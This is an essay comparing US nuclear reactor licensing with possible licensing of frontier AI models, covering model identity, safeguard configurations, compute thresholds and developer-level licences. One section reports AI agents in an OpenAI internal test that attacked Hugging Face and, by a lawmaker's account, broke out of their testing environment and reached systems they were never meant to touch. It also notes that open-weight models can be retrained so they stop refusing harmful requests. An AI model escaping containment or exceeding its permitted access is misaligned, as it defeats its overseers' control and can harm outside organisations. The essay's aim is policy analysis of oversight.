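# Licensing AI models that keep changing: where the reactor model of approval fails and what could replace it

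## How reactor licensing works and what it assumes

Under licensing, nobody may carry on an activity until a public authority has examined it and given permission. Governments license surgeons, airlines and nuclear power plants. Since 2023, some people inside and outside the AI industry have proposed licensing the most capable AI models. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called for a US federal agency that would license the creation of models above a certain capability level. In *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy* (2023), the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf compared his proposal with the licences that nuclear plant operators must hold.

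A nuclear regulator approves a documented plant that one company runs at a known site, and judges later changes against the documents. AI developers replace or adjust their models every few weeks. Outsiders alter them, anyone who holds the file can copy it, and people keep discovering what a model can do long after training ends. An authority that wanted to license such models would need to understand how the reactor method works to know which parts it could keep.

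### Two steps and one report

American reactor licensing goes back to the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The Atomic Energy Commission administered it until 1975, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over. Section 185 of the Act sets out the procedure. The applicant first gets a construction permit, which states the earliest and latest dates for completing the work. After building the plant, the applicant files the information needed to bring the original application up to date. The commission then issues an operating licence if it finds that the plant will run "in conformity with the application as amended" and with the law, and if nobody has shown good cause against granting it.

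The central document in reactor licensing is the safety analysis report, in which the applicant describes the design and site, analyses hypothetical accidents, and explains which plant features would prevent them or lessen their effects. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process* (2020), the agency's staff check every part of the application, from the local geology to the applicant's technical qualifications, against the regulations and write up their findings in a safety evaluation report. The independent Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards gives the commissioners its own opinion, and a licensing board holds a public hearing before the NRC issues a construction permit. For the operating licence, the applicant files a final safety analysis report with the finished design and the operating and emergency procedures, and the staff and committee conduct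 another review. This time a hearing takes place only if someone whose interests are at stake asks for one.

In *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court decided how sure the commission must be of a reactor's safety before allowing construction. A company wanted to build a fast breeder reactor, then a fairly new type, on Lake Erie about 35 miles from the centre of Detroit. The advisory committee had been noncommittal at best about its safety, and three labour unions opposed the permit. An appeals court held that the commission had to make the same definitive finding of safety before construction as before operation. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that a construction permit required only reasonable assurance that a plant "of the general type proposed" could run at that location without undue risk. The commission could make the definitive finding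 later, when it decided on the operating licence.

The NRC still licenses construction and operation separately. In March 2026 it allowed a TerraPower subsidiary to build a sodium-cooled reactor at Kemmerer, Wyoming. According to POWER magazine's *A Historic First*, the commissioners stressed that they were not approving the design. The company expects to finish building by the end of February 2031. It must then submit a final report on the plant as built and obtain a separate licence to run it for 40 years.

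Since 1989 applicants have also been able to seek a combined licence, which joins the two permissions and lists in advance the inspections and tests that the finished plant must pass. The NRC completed a further framework, Part 53, in March 2026, according to POWER magazine's *How Trump's EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026). But the two-step route accounts for 98% of the plants now running in the country, according to Third Way's *New Nuclear Reactor Licensing 101*, and the newer routes all still require a safety analysis report. What regulators call the licensing basis is the documented design, analyses and conditions on which the authority granted the licence and against which it judges later changes. The safety analysis report and the limits and conditions in the licence make up most of it.

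### What the method takes for granted

Reactors, like AI models, change after they are approved. Operators replace components, rewrite procedures and raise power output over a plant's life. The NRC's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999) explains that since 1962 operators have been allowed to make some of these changes without prior approval if the changes pass certain tests against the safety analysis report. Designs also change during construction. The builders of Vogtle Units 3 and 4 had to seek approval for design changes, some of which the NRC now thinks may not have mattered to safety. According to POWER magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (2026), the agency proposed in July 2026 to give builders more freedom to make such changes, and its chairman wanted the commissioners to have a final version around the turn of the year.

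The method needs a description of the plant that stays fixed long enough for someone to compare a proposed change with it. The operator and the NRC work from the same report, so even when they disagree, they are discussing the same equipment. The review also covers the site, including the nearby population, the seismology and the emergency plan, and the finding in the Lake Erie case applied to one type of reactor at one location. The licence is also tied to the operator, because under section 184 of the Act it cannot pass to anyone else, even indirectly through a change in who controls it, unless the commission consents in writing.

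Finally, a reactor is a physical object that nobody can copy. The nearest thing to a copy is a certified standard design, which the NRC approves independently of any site and later applicants can cite. But a design alone poses no danger. Each plant built from it takes years to construct and needs its own licence.

### How developers make and change an AI model

A large language model, the kind of AI model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, starts as a network of billions of adjustable numbers. During training, the developer's computers feed the network enormous amounts of text, have it predict the next fragment, and adjust the numbers slightly to improve the prediction. The final numbers, called the model weights, are stored in a file and determine how the model turns input into output. Engineers don't choose the weights one by one and can't reliably tell from them what the model will be able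 to do.

Laws that single out frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, often identify them by the amount of computation used to train them. A common threshold is 10^26 operations. The European Union's AI Act uses a lower threshold, and presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" starting at 10^25 operations (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025, *Catastrophic Liability*).

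A trained model can always be trained further. This is called fine-tuning, and the developer or someone else can do it. It changes the model's weights and usually takes a small fraction of the data and computing power used in the original training. Developers fine-tune models to follow instructions, to get better at a skill such as programming, and to refuse dangerous requests. Refusal training is one kind of safeguard, a measure within or around a model that blocks harmful use. Another is a classifier, a separate and usually smaller model that screens users' requests and the main model's answers.

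The model and its safeguards often sit inside a scaffold, or harness, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated attempts. A model on its own responds to a programming problem with text, but inside a scaffold the same weights can run the code, read the error message and try again, perhaps for hours.

The developer can then release the model in two main ways. It can serve the model, keeping the weights on computers it controls while users send requests over the internet. The developer can change a served model's weights, safeguards or scaffold overnight, and the product may keep the same name. Or it can publish the weights. Anyone can download, run and alter such an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall it.

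### Where AI models do not fit

Frequent updates are the most obvious problem with licensing AI models this way. When a reactor operator replaces a valve, the rest of the plant still matches the report. Retraining an AI model, however, can change all its weights at once, and then nobody can say in advance which earlier test results still hold.

The leading AI model also changes much faster than a reactor can be reviewed. Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation that tracks AI progress, counted 17 changes of lead on its index of model capabilities from February 2024 through June 2026, with a median time at the top of about seven weeks. Reactor reviews have become much quicker, but they still take a year or more. An executive order of May 2025 set an 18-month deadline for decisions on new construction and operating licences, and the NRC (2026) put its review of the construction permit for Clinch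 River, a small modular reactor of the Tennessee Valley Authority, at 14 months. TerraPower applied for its Kemmerer permit in March 2024 and received it two years later. The application ran to 14,000 pages and had taken years to prepare, according to Mondaq's *TerraPower Successfully Navigates The NRC Permitting Process* (2026). At one change every seven weeks, the leading AI model would change about eleven times during a single 18-month review, and a reactor on the two-step route goes through two reviews.

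This comparison is rough because Epoch's count includes only new models that took the lead. It leaves out updates to models already in service and new models that fell short of first place, so an authority would probably have more to review than the figure suggests. A reactor review also covers much that an AI authority could skip, such as the environmental statement, which alone took three to six years in past commercial proceedings, according to POWER magazine's *NRC Clears Long Mott's Environmental Review on a Faster Path*. An AI review need not last 18 months, but it would have to be much shorter than that to finish while people were still using the model under review.

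People other than the developer also change AI models. Outsiders may not rebuild a reactor's cooling system, and the operator is responsible for the plant no matter who does the work. But business customers fine-tune AI models through the developer's service, software companies write new scaffolds for them, and anyone with modest equipment can retrain an open-weight model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. The developer, who would have held the licence, may never learn of these changes.

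AI models are very easy to copy, and every copy works as well as the original. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, drew a contrast with the Cuban missile crisis: the missile silos were visible despite their camouflage, whereas someone could smuggle a finished superintelligence around on a hard drive. A licence for one site does little to control a model that can be copied to a thousand sites within a day.

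The hardest mismatch to fix seems to be that some of an AI model's capabilities are discovered only after it has been approved. Engineers calculate what a reactor will do from its design. They do miss hazards, and the NRC can impose new requirements on a plant it has already approved, but nobody discovers ten years later that the plant can also do something quite different. AI is general-purpose, so testers cannot work through a closed list of uses. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) put this difference first in its comparison of AI with nuclear weapons. What testers find also depends on elicitation, the effort they put into making a model show the most it can do. A better scaffold can reveal an ability in unchanged weights, so that a previously accurate description of the model becomes inaccurate. The blogger aashishreddy sees the same difficulty in insurance, arguing that insurers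 could model the risk of nuclear plants because designs were relatively stable, failures had physical limits and past incidents supplied data.

### Who draws the comparison, and who rejects it

Khlaaf's October 2023 article in *TIME* argues against a general licensing scheme for AI, although its title sounds like an endorsement of reactor-style licences. Khlaaf, who used to assess and verify the safety of nuclear plants, according to DailyAI, argues that AI systems contain no special component that would justify such a scheme. They run on ordinary hardware and software, so any definition broad enough to cover them would also cover much else and would reserve basic building blocks for a privileged few. She wants AI laboratories to adopt the nuclear industry's engineering discipline instead. Nuclear regulators examine every component, down to the concrete, because small failures can compound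 into catastrophes, and she thinks laboratories could apply the same methods to high-risk uses now. She also finds it inconsistent to invoke nuclear danger while calling the EU's much milder AI Act over-regulation.

Her objection about breadth is strong against a licence for "AI" in general, but weaker against one that applies only above a very high computing threshold, which few developers reach. Her own proposal is hard to apply because nobody can yet test a portion of a model's weights separately and write down how it fails, as a nuclear engineer can with a valve.

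Most critics of nuclear analogies target international non-proliferation controls rather than reactor licensing. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, respond to Altman and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who had held up the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a guide for governing AI. Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, also criticizes the agency's safeguards, the inspections that give confidence that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. RSIS (2023), a Singapore institute, was more favorable and held that AI regulators have much to learn from the nuclear experience, but it too started from the calls for an AI counterpart to the IAEA. Accounting for uranium is a different job from reviewing a reactor's cooling system, so someone could accept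 everything the critics say about safeguards and still think reactor licensing is a good model for AI.

Kierans and colleagues make that separation explicitly, comparing a runaway AI system with a reactor meltdown and leaving the arms race aside. They would borrow documentation, governance and liability practices from the nuclear industry, including the principle that an operator with inadequate security stays liable for harm that third parties cause. They recommend certification by a federal body and suggest that a cap on liability could encourage participation. Critics had objected that nuclear weapons, unlike AI, are centrally controlled and have clear physical constraints. Kierans and colleagues reply that their focus on civilian power addresses such concerns. It does so only partly, because a power reactor is tied to its site, fuel and owner as firmly as a missile is, and an AI model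 has no such ties.

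## Defining what the licence covers

A reactor licence covers one plant at one site, and it is still the same plant after the operator replaces a pump. An AI model is not a single physical object that can be identified this way, so an authority would need a rule for when a changed or copied model still counts as the one it approved. This rule would define the model's regulatory identity. Without it, neither the developer nor the authority could tell whether the product on sale today is licensed. The authority would also have to decide which updates need permission, because an update might need it even if the model still counts as the same one. A reactor operator, for example, needs the NRC's permission to raise the power of a reactor that is already licensed.

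### Four possible definitions

The narrowest option is to license the exact file of weights. Software can identify the file by its cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that changes if even one bit of the file does. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), a proposed scheme for managing AI systems inside companies, includes this kind of check on a model's weights, alongside an "AI bill of materials" that lists its architecture, training data and fine-tuning history. A licence defined this way would still cover copies of the file and a model given new instructions or tools. It would not cover a model that had been trained further or quantised, which means storing the weights at lower precision so that the model needs less memory.

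A developer could exploit this definition by removing the safeguards and truthfully reporting that the licensed file had not changed. If the authority recorded a defect against one file, the developer could also change a single weight by an amount no user would notice and submit the result as a new model with a clean record.

A wider definition adds the safeguards and the system prompt, the standing instructions the developer places ahead of every conversation. The licence then covers a configuration, and editing the prompt or retraining a classifier produces a different one. Taken literally, this definition would put developers at a disadvantage for fixing a weak safeguard quickly. It would also give them a reason to put whatever they wanted to change often into parts the definition leaves out, such as tools, memory or the software that decides which model answers a request. *From Traceability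 to Justifiability* (2026) gives an example from Vercel, a hosting company. A deployment there cannot change after it is created, but a customer can rewrite the routing rules so that a different model answers while the deployment keeps its identity.

The authority could also license the served product, meaning whatever users reach under one name or internet address. It would count as the same product as long as its name and stated functions stayed the same. This definition covers the scaffold and matches what customers think they are buying. However, a developer could abuse it by changing the weights or settings behind the name without telling anyone, although outsiders can sometimes detect the change by testing the service's answers. The definition also fails for open-weight models, which anyone can serve from any address.

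The widest definition covers every model that a developer makes from one training run. Fine-tuned versions, quantised copies and new products all count as the same model, and only a new training run produces a different one. A developer could exploit this by continuing to train the same base model for years under the first version's approval, adding abilities that nobody had reviewed.

### One set of weights, two products

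On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a few vetted partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the company's tests, describes them as two configurations of one model with the same weights. Fable 5 has additional classifiers for requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, building frontier AI models, and distillation (training another model on its outputs). Mythos 5 lacks some of these safeguards.

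If the licence covered the weights, Fable and Mythos would share one licence. Anthropic could then offer Mythos to everyone without a new approval, unless the licence also set conditions on its use. If the licence covered the configuration, each would need its own approval.

Anthropic reported at launch that more than 95% of Fable sessions ran without the classifiers intervening, and that Fable performed effectively the same as Mythos in those sessions. But the two differ widely in cybersecurity, one of the areas an authority would worry about most. On tests such as writing code to exploit software flaws, Mythos scored well ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. Fable scored about the same as Opus 4.8, because its classifiers passed those requests to that model. Defining the licensed model by its weights would therefore miss the difference that matters most for safety.

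The configuration definition is also hard to apply here, because it is unclear how many configurations there are. Anthropic also planned a third version for selected biologists, with the biology and chemistry safeguards off and the cybersecurity ones on. Fable works differently depending on how people reach it. In Anthropic's own apps, a request that triggers a classifier goes to the most recent Opus model. Developers who connect their programs directly to Fable get a refusal by default, though they can choose a fallback model. Because the apps use the most recent Opus, the release of a new Opus changes some of Fable's answers even if nobody has changed Fable.

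The configuration also changed quickly. By 11 June Anthropic had altered how the safeguard on frontier AI development behaved, so on a strict reading the original Fable 5 existed for at most two days. Edits to the system prompt can matter just as much. Anthropic's testers found that the model had become worse in some respects at handling conversations about suicide and self-harm, and the company largely dealt with this by updating the system prompt of its chat service, claude.ai. A licence for the weights alone would not cover most of that fix.

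A narrow definition also makes it harder to reuse evidence. Anthropic's expert red-teaming on biological and chemical weapons, in which specialists probe a model for dangerous help, used an earlier version of Mythos 5 that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic did not directly compare this version with the final one, but expected their dangerous capabilities to be broadly similar. That expectation is reasonable, and testing a version that refuses less probably gives a better picture of what the model can do. But if the licence were defined by the model's weights, the evidence would be about a different model from the one the authority was licensing.

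US officials made separate decisions about the two products. After export controls led Anthropic to suspend both, the government approved the return of Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and lifted the controls on both products on 30 June. In between, Anthropic trained a new classifier for Fable, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* reported that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". The officials seem to have been judging safeguards and customers more than model weights, although none of this was licensing in the reactor sense.

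### The European Commission's answer

The European Union chose the widest definition. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025), the European Commission acknowledged that it is difficult to say where one model ends and another begins when developers distil, quantise and merge models, so it defined "model" broadly. Under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle starts with the large pre-training run that builds its general capabilities. Everything the provider does to the model after that run, whether before or after release, belongs to the same lifecycle.

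*Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, summarised the rule as "never a new model". The rule applies only to the original provider and anyone working on its behalf. Another company that modifies the model can become the provider of a new one, and the Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. So the same fine-tuning could count as creating a new model or not, depending on who did it. The Commission's guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

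Under this approach, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are one model. Fable's classifiers would not put it in a lower risk class either, because the Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason to exclude a model from the "systemic risk" category. Models in that category face the AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models.

Under the broad definition, a provider cannot escape its duties by renaming an update. The provider must keep the model's documentation current and, for a model with systemic risk, assess and reduce those risks throughout the lifecycle, which begins well before release. The definition also avoids disputes at each update about whether the result is a new model.

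The definition does not account for how much a model has changed, so a provider could greatly extend a model's abilities through later training and it would still count as the same model. Distillation fits the definition awkwardly, because a provider might use an existing model's outputs to train a new network from scratch, which would inherit abilities from the existing model but have its own pre-training run. Outsiders may also be unable to tell where one model line ends. Anthropic followed June's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, and its *System Card* (2026) for the new pair again describes two configurations of one model. The new pair is the same model as the June pair in the Commission's sense only if both came from the same pre-training run, which the version numbers do not show.

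The EU can use such a broad definition of a model because the AI Act does not require the Commission to approve a general-purpose model before release. The provider's duties continue whether or not the model has changed, so counting later versions as the same model only makes those duties last longer. If a licensing authority used the same definition, one approval would cover everything the developer later built on the same base, unless the authority had a separate rule for reviewing changes.

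### Why a hash is not a design document

A broad identity hides a lot, so an authority might prefer the precision of a hash. Like a reactor's design documents, a hash identifies exactly what the authority approved. But the design documents also let engineers predict what the plant will do. Engineers can use the fuel's composition, the core's layout and the coolant's flow to calculate how hot the fuel will get and what will happen if a pump stops. They check these methods against experiments, and the regulator can repeat the calculations. If the plant matches the documents, the predictions apply to it, within known margins.

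Nobody can tell what a model can do from a list of its weights or a hash of its file, so developers have to run the model and test it. For example, when Anthropic launched Fable and Mythos, it described having its models predict how a genetic modification would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. Mythos-class models outperformed specialised protein models, even though Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for the task. This ability could help researchers develop gene therapies, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

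A matching hash therefore shows that the file in service is the file the testers examined, but not that the file is safe. If the testers missed a dangerous ability, every copy with the correct hash has it too. The model's performance also depends on the tools it is given, which the hash does not cover. Anthropic found that a persistent file-based memory improved Fable 5's results in the card game *Slay the Spire* three times as much as it improved Opus 4.8's. The authority could not measure a tool's effect on one model and assume the same effect on the next.

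### Identifiers and registries

Whatever definition an authority chose, it would need a register of approved models. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes national registries in which developers would enter frontier models before deployment and confirm or update the entries twice a year. Developers could group models into families and keep details only for the most capable members. The proposal explicitly leaves out licensing, and its schedule would be too slow for a licence that covered a configuration, because the safeguards could change every few days while an entry went months without an update.

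The EU has a standard form for some of this information. It is part of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025), which providers can voluntarily use to show that they comply with the AI Act. The provider enters a unique identifier for the model, the names of the public versions that the document covers, and evidence of authenticity where available (copy of the form in IBF Solutions, *Model Documentation Form*). For a model that people can download, the evidence can be a secure hash. For a model offered as a service, an internet address is enough, even though the provider could change the model at that address without telling anyone.

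Engineers who need to know exactly which model they are running can use a manifest, a structured record stored beside the weights. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), which reports further training of the DeepSeek-V4 models, identifies models this way and treats the served name and address only as an entry point. As soon as each training stage finishes, software records its files, settings and parent model in a manifest, so nobody has to reconstruct the history later. A regulator could ask for much the same record.

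Few commercial platforms work this way. *From Traceability to Justifiability* surveyed 27 platforms for building agents or serving models and found that none identifies the full configuration with a hash of its contents by default. Sixteen default to names or version numbers, which record only changes that somebody chose to label. The same study cites an earlier finding that 40.87% of weight changes on the largest public model registry appeared in neither the model's name nor its documentation.

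Other proposals attach the identifier to something besides the model file. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), each AI agent gets an identity with its own private key, and a clone of the underlying model does not inherit it. A regulator that had approved only version 2.1 for some use could check the version tag in the agent's record. It would also have to check the weights that are actually running, because an operator could swap them and leave the old tag in place. *AICID* (2026) proposes identifiers for AI systems that write scientific papers, recording the model's name and version along with a human operator who answers for the work. *AI Model Passport* (2025), a proposal for health care, gives a verifiable identity to the datasets and development stages as well as to the finished model.

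To help identify open-weight models that have lost their labels, developers can hide watermarks in the weights, and researchers are working on ways to infer whether one model came from another, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) acknowledges that people can circumvent such methods. The methods therefore cannot replace a register.

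An authority should probably combine the definitions. It could attach the developer's continuing duties to the model line, so that a new name never ends them. It could grant approval to particular configurations, because safeguards greatly affect how dangerous a model is. Hashes would then tie each test result to the exact files tested.

The table shows whether a model counts as the same model after each of five common changes by its developer. A reinforcement-learning refresh is a further round of training in which the model attempts tasks and software adjusts its weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

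| What the licence covers | Prompt edit | Safeguard update | Quantisation | Reinforcement-learning refresh | New tool access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact weight file | Same | Same for a new classifier, different for new refusal training | Different | Different | Same |
| Weights, system prompt and safeguards | Different | Different | Different | Different | Same, unless the prompt changes too |
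| Served product | Same | Same | Same | Same | Different if it adds a function |
| Model line from one training run | Same | Same | Same | Same | Same |

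## Choosing whether to license the developer, the model or the deployment

A reactor and its operator stay together for decades, so a regulator doesn't have to choose between licensing the company and licensing the machine. An AI model is easily separated from its developer. The developer can run it privately for months before any customer sees it, then serve it in several forms or publish the weights for others to run. An authority would therefore have to decide whether to license a company to develop models, the training of a particular model, or that model's release.

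### Permission to train and permission to release

Detailed proposals to license frontier models date from 2023. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argued that self-regulation was unlikely to protect the public and that governments might license "the deployment and potentially the development" of frontier AI. The white paper had 24 contributors, including some at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, but not every contributor endorsed every claim. Licensing was one option it discussed, and another was a supervisory authority that could punish companies for breaking safety standards.

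The scheme would apply to models that could have dangerous abilities, whether or not anyone had found them. To identify these models, Anderljung and colleagues suggested starting with those trained using a very large amount of computation. They admitted that their definition was too imprecise for a statute. They also proposed safety standards, which an authority would presumably check developers against. Under these standards, a developer would assess a model's dangerous abilities and how well it could control the model, and let outside experts examine it. Depending on the results, the developer might release the model freely, release it with safeguards or keep it back. If significant new information emerged after release, the developer would repeat the assessment and update the safeguards.

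When the authority licenses development, before training, there is no model to test, so it can examine only the plan, the computing budget and the company's security. When it licenses deployment, it can test the finished model, but the developer has already been running it for some time. Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) proposed requiring approval at both points for the largest projects, and monitoring after release. The arrangement resembles the NRC's construction permit and operating licence. The main difficulties Salvador identified include unsanctioned deployment and deciding what evidence would show that a model is ready for release.

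The other common comparison was with drug approval by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell found several ways in which this model fits AI badly. A drug company tests the same molecule that it later sells, whereas an AI authority would struggle to define the product. Drug trials measure harm to the people who take the drug, while the harms from AI are deeply uncertain and might spread far beyond its users. Many actors also shape an AI model over its life. Carpenter and Ezell still thought that better testing methods and lessons from other approval schemes could overcome some of these problems.

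The proposal reached Congress on 10 November 2026, when Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act, which comes close to a deployment licence. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to covered models before first releasing them, and again before deploying substantially modified versions. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and a developer could generally deploy the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations.

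The review would last 30 days, with a possible extension of 30 more. Sixty days is longer than the seven weeks or so that the leading model typically stays in front, and a developer that modified its model often could spend much of the year under review. Under the bill, the developer may deploy anyway if the government misses the deadline, so an understaffed agency would end up approving models by default. A finished reactor, by contrast, stays idle until the NRC grants an operating licence, however long that takes.

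### Why training compute makes a weak trigger

The authority needs a test for which models to cover, whether it licenses training or release. Many proposals have used training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that this test is already failing and that lawmakers should concentrate on the companies instead.

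California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Nobody had shown that models become dangerous at that level of compute. Most supporters treated the number as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4. A compute threshold makes most sense if models become more capable mainly through bigger training runs.

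OpenAI's next advance, o1, came out in the same month. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train it to reason through a problem before answering, and it did much better than other frontier models at mathematics and programming. The same weights also gave better results when more computation went into reasoning about each answer, and a count of training compute leaves out that gain. OpenAI also released o1-mini, a far smaller model that still beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics.

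Ball and Ramakrishnan think that o1-mini would almost certainly have fallen below California's threshold, and they report that people disagree about whether o1 would have. Their evidence on size is thin, since it comes from a Microsoft research paper that put an early version of o1 at about 300 billion weights and o1-mini at 100 billion, and they warn that these figures could be wrong. But nobody disputes that o1-mini was much smaller than o1, and o3-mini soon matched the full o1 in mathematics and coding.

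The example is a weaker objection to a threshold meant only to catch the strongest model of the day. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves expect the most powerful models of the next few years to exceed any threshold set now. But by then many other models will exceed it too, and an agency with few technical staff would have to spend its time on models well behind the frontier.

Computation is also hard to count. When pre-training used roughly 99 percent of the total, the method of counting the rest hardly mattered. By 2025 industry observers put the share of later training at 10 to 20 percent, and many expected it to rise. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the count should include computation used to generate artificial training data. Training runs often fail and restart from an earlier saved point, so a law would need to specify whether the repeated stretch counts twice. It would also need a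 rule for experimental techniques that the developer tried but that did not improve the model. If a model kept learning while in service, training could not be separated from use, and counting all the computation would bring a great many models under the law.

Their most awkward case concerns AI systems that do AI research. Suppose a covered model helps discover a more efficient design, and the developer uses that design to train a new model that stays below the threshold. A law could cover the new model because a covered model contributed to its design, but someone would then have to work out how much of the discovery came from the old model and how much from the researchers.

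A legislature could answer all these questions, as Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge. But US states might give different answers, and a developer near the threshold would have reason to arrange its training to stay below it. The authority could end up auditing training runs without improving safety.

A law could instead apply to any model with specified dangerous abilities, which would avoid the counting. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that this would give developers a reason not to look for such abilities, and the public currently depends on developers to look. That effort would be hard to replace quickly because outside testers have much less access to unreleased models.

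### Licensing the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording for a law would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American firms are at the frontier. These firms change more slowly than their models, and a legislator without a technical background can understand a budget more easily than a training method.

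They compare AI developers with banks rather than drug makers. A drug maker's actions rarely make a drug more dangerous once it has left the factory, so it makes sense to approve the drug. A bank's products can become risky overnight if its internal processes fail, so regulators supervise the bank. A served AI model is more like a bank's product, because the developer can change it at any time and its safeguards protect people only while somebody maintains them.

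An authority that licensed the developer could examine the company's practices as well as its models, such as how it guards its algorithmic secrets and whether it screens employees for anyone who might sabotage its safety systems. It could also consider the combined risk of the company's models. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a company with a highly capable autonomous model that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology, and a much weaker model that has it. The combination could be riskier than either model alone.

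Licensing the developer makes updates easier to handle. The developer would report at regular intervals on any major new capability or dangerous tendency in the models it was training, storing or deploying. Between those reports, it would also report any decision likely to substantially increase a model's capability or the risk of severe harm. It would make no legal difference whether the developer called the result a new model or a new version of the old one.

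This works well for reporting. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open what duties a law should impose, from disclosure to oversight like that of nuclear plants, and they don't argue for a licence in particular. If the developer had to wait for permission, somebody would again have to decide which gains in capability were substantial enough to need approval, and developers would have an incentive to argue that their latest update fell short.

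A developer licence is also poorly suited to dealing with one dangerous release. A company with good procedures can still misjudge a model, and if it has published the weights it can't take them back. The authority could suspend the company's licence, but it would probably hesitate, because that might cut off hundreds of millions of users over one bad update. The authority would also need some power over individual releases.

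A spending threshold deliberately excludes small developers. That spares them paperwork and lets the authority concentrate on a few companies, but it depends on dangerous abilities staying expensive. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that if such abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, a law aimed at the largest companies might not be adequate, and they say they have no very good answer. Strict rules on possessing and using powerful models are one possibility, but Ball and Ramakrishnan worry about the harm to personal liberty and doubt that such rules would work without close international coordination.

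A law can apply the same spending test to foreign developers, but the authority can't inspect their laboratories without the other country's help. One such developer, the Chinese company DeepSeek, was among those that replicated o1's approach. Someone who downloads an open-weight model escapes licensing even more completely, because they have spent almost nothing and the original developer's licence doesn't bind them.

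Ball and Ramakrishnan worry less that a large developer would split its spending among subsidiaries. Banking regulators already have tests for whether companies are under common control, and there are so few frontier developers that an attempt would be obvious.

### The attack on Hugging Face

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share models. The agents were in an internal test that prompted models to attempt advanced software exploitation. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the test used a model OpenAI had not released.

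Representative Erin Houchin spoke in support of a new bill on frontier AI in the week that OpenAI disclosed the breach. In a press release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, she said that one of the country's most advanced AI systems had broken out of its developer's testing environment and reached systems it was never supposed to touch.

A licence for deployment would have come too late, because the harm happened while the developer was still finding out what the model could do. The NRC can wait until a reactor is nearly ready to run before making its definitive safety finding, because a plant without fuel can't melt down. But a model can act as soon as it has weights, and the developer tests it by letting it act.

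Requiring a full safety assessment before any use would not solve this, because the assessment requires using the model. An authority could instead license the developer to train and test under conditions covering, for example, how it isolates agents from the internet and who can stop a test, and require separate permission for release. The authority would also need to inspect the test environment, because a written promise of isolation would achieve little if the system under test could break out, as Houchin said this one had.

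The AI Kill Switch Act would probably not have covered the breach that OpenAI disclosed two days before Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill. The bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. But as Broadband Breakfast pointed out, the bill covers systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents in structured testing.

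### How current rules combine the options

The most developed bill in Congress, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, covers developers based on their training compute and assigns them to tiers of duties based on their revenue and spending. Those figures cover the previous 36 months and include affiliated companies. Developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tier below.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties added |
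|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report when deploying a new or substantially modified model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Register; publish and follow a risk framework; undergo a yearly outside audit; report on risks from internal use |
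| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Hire a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

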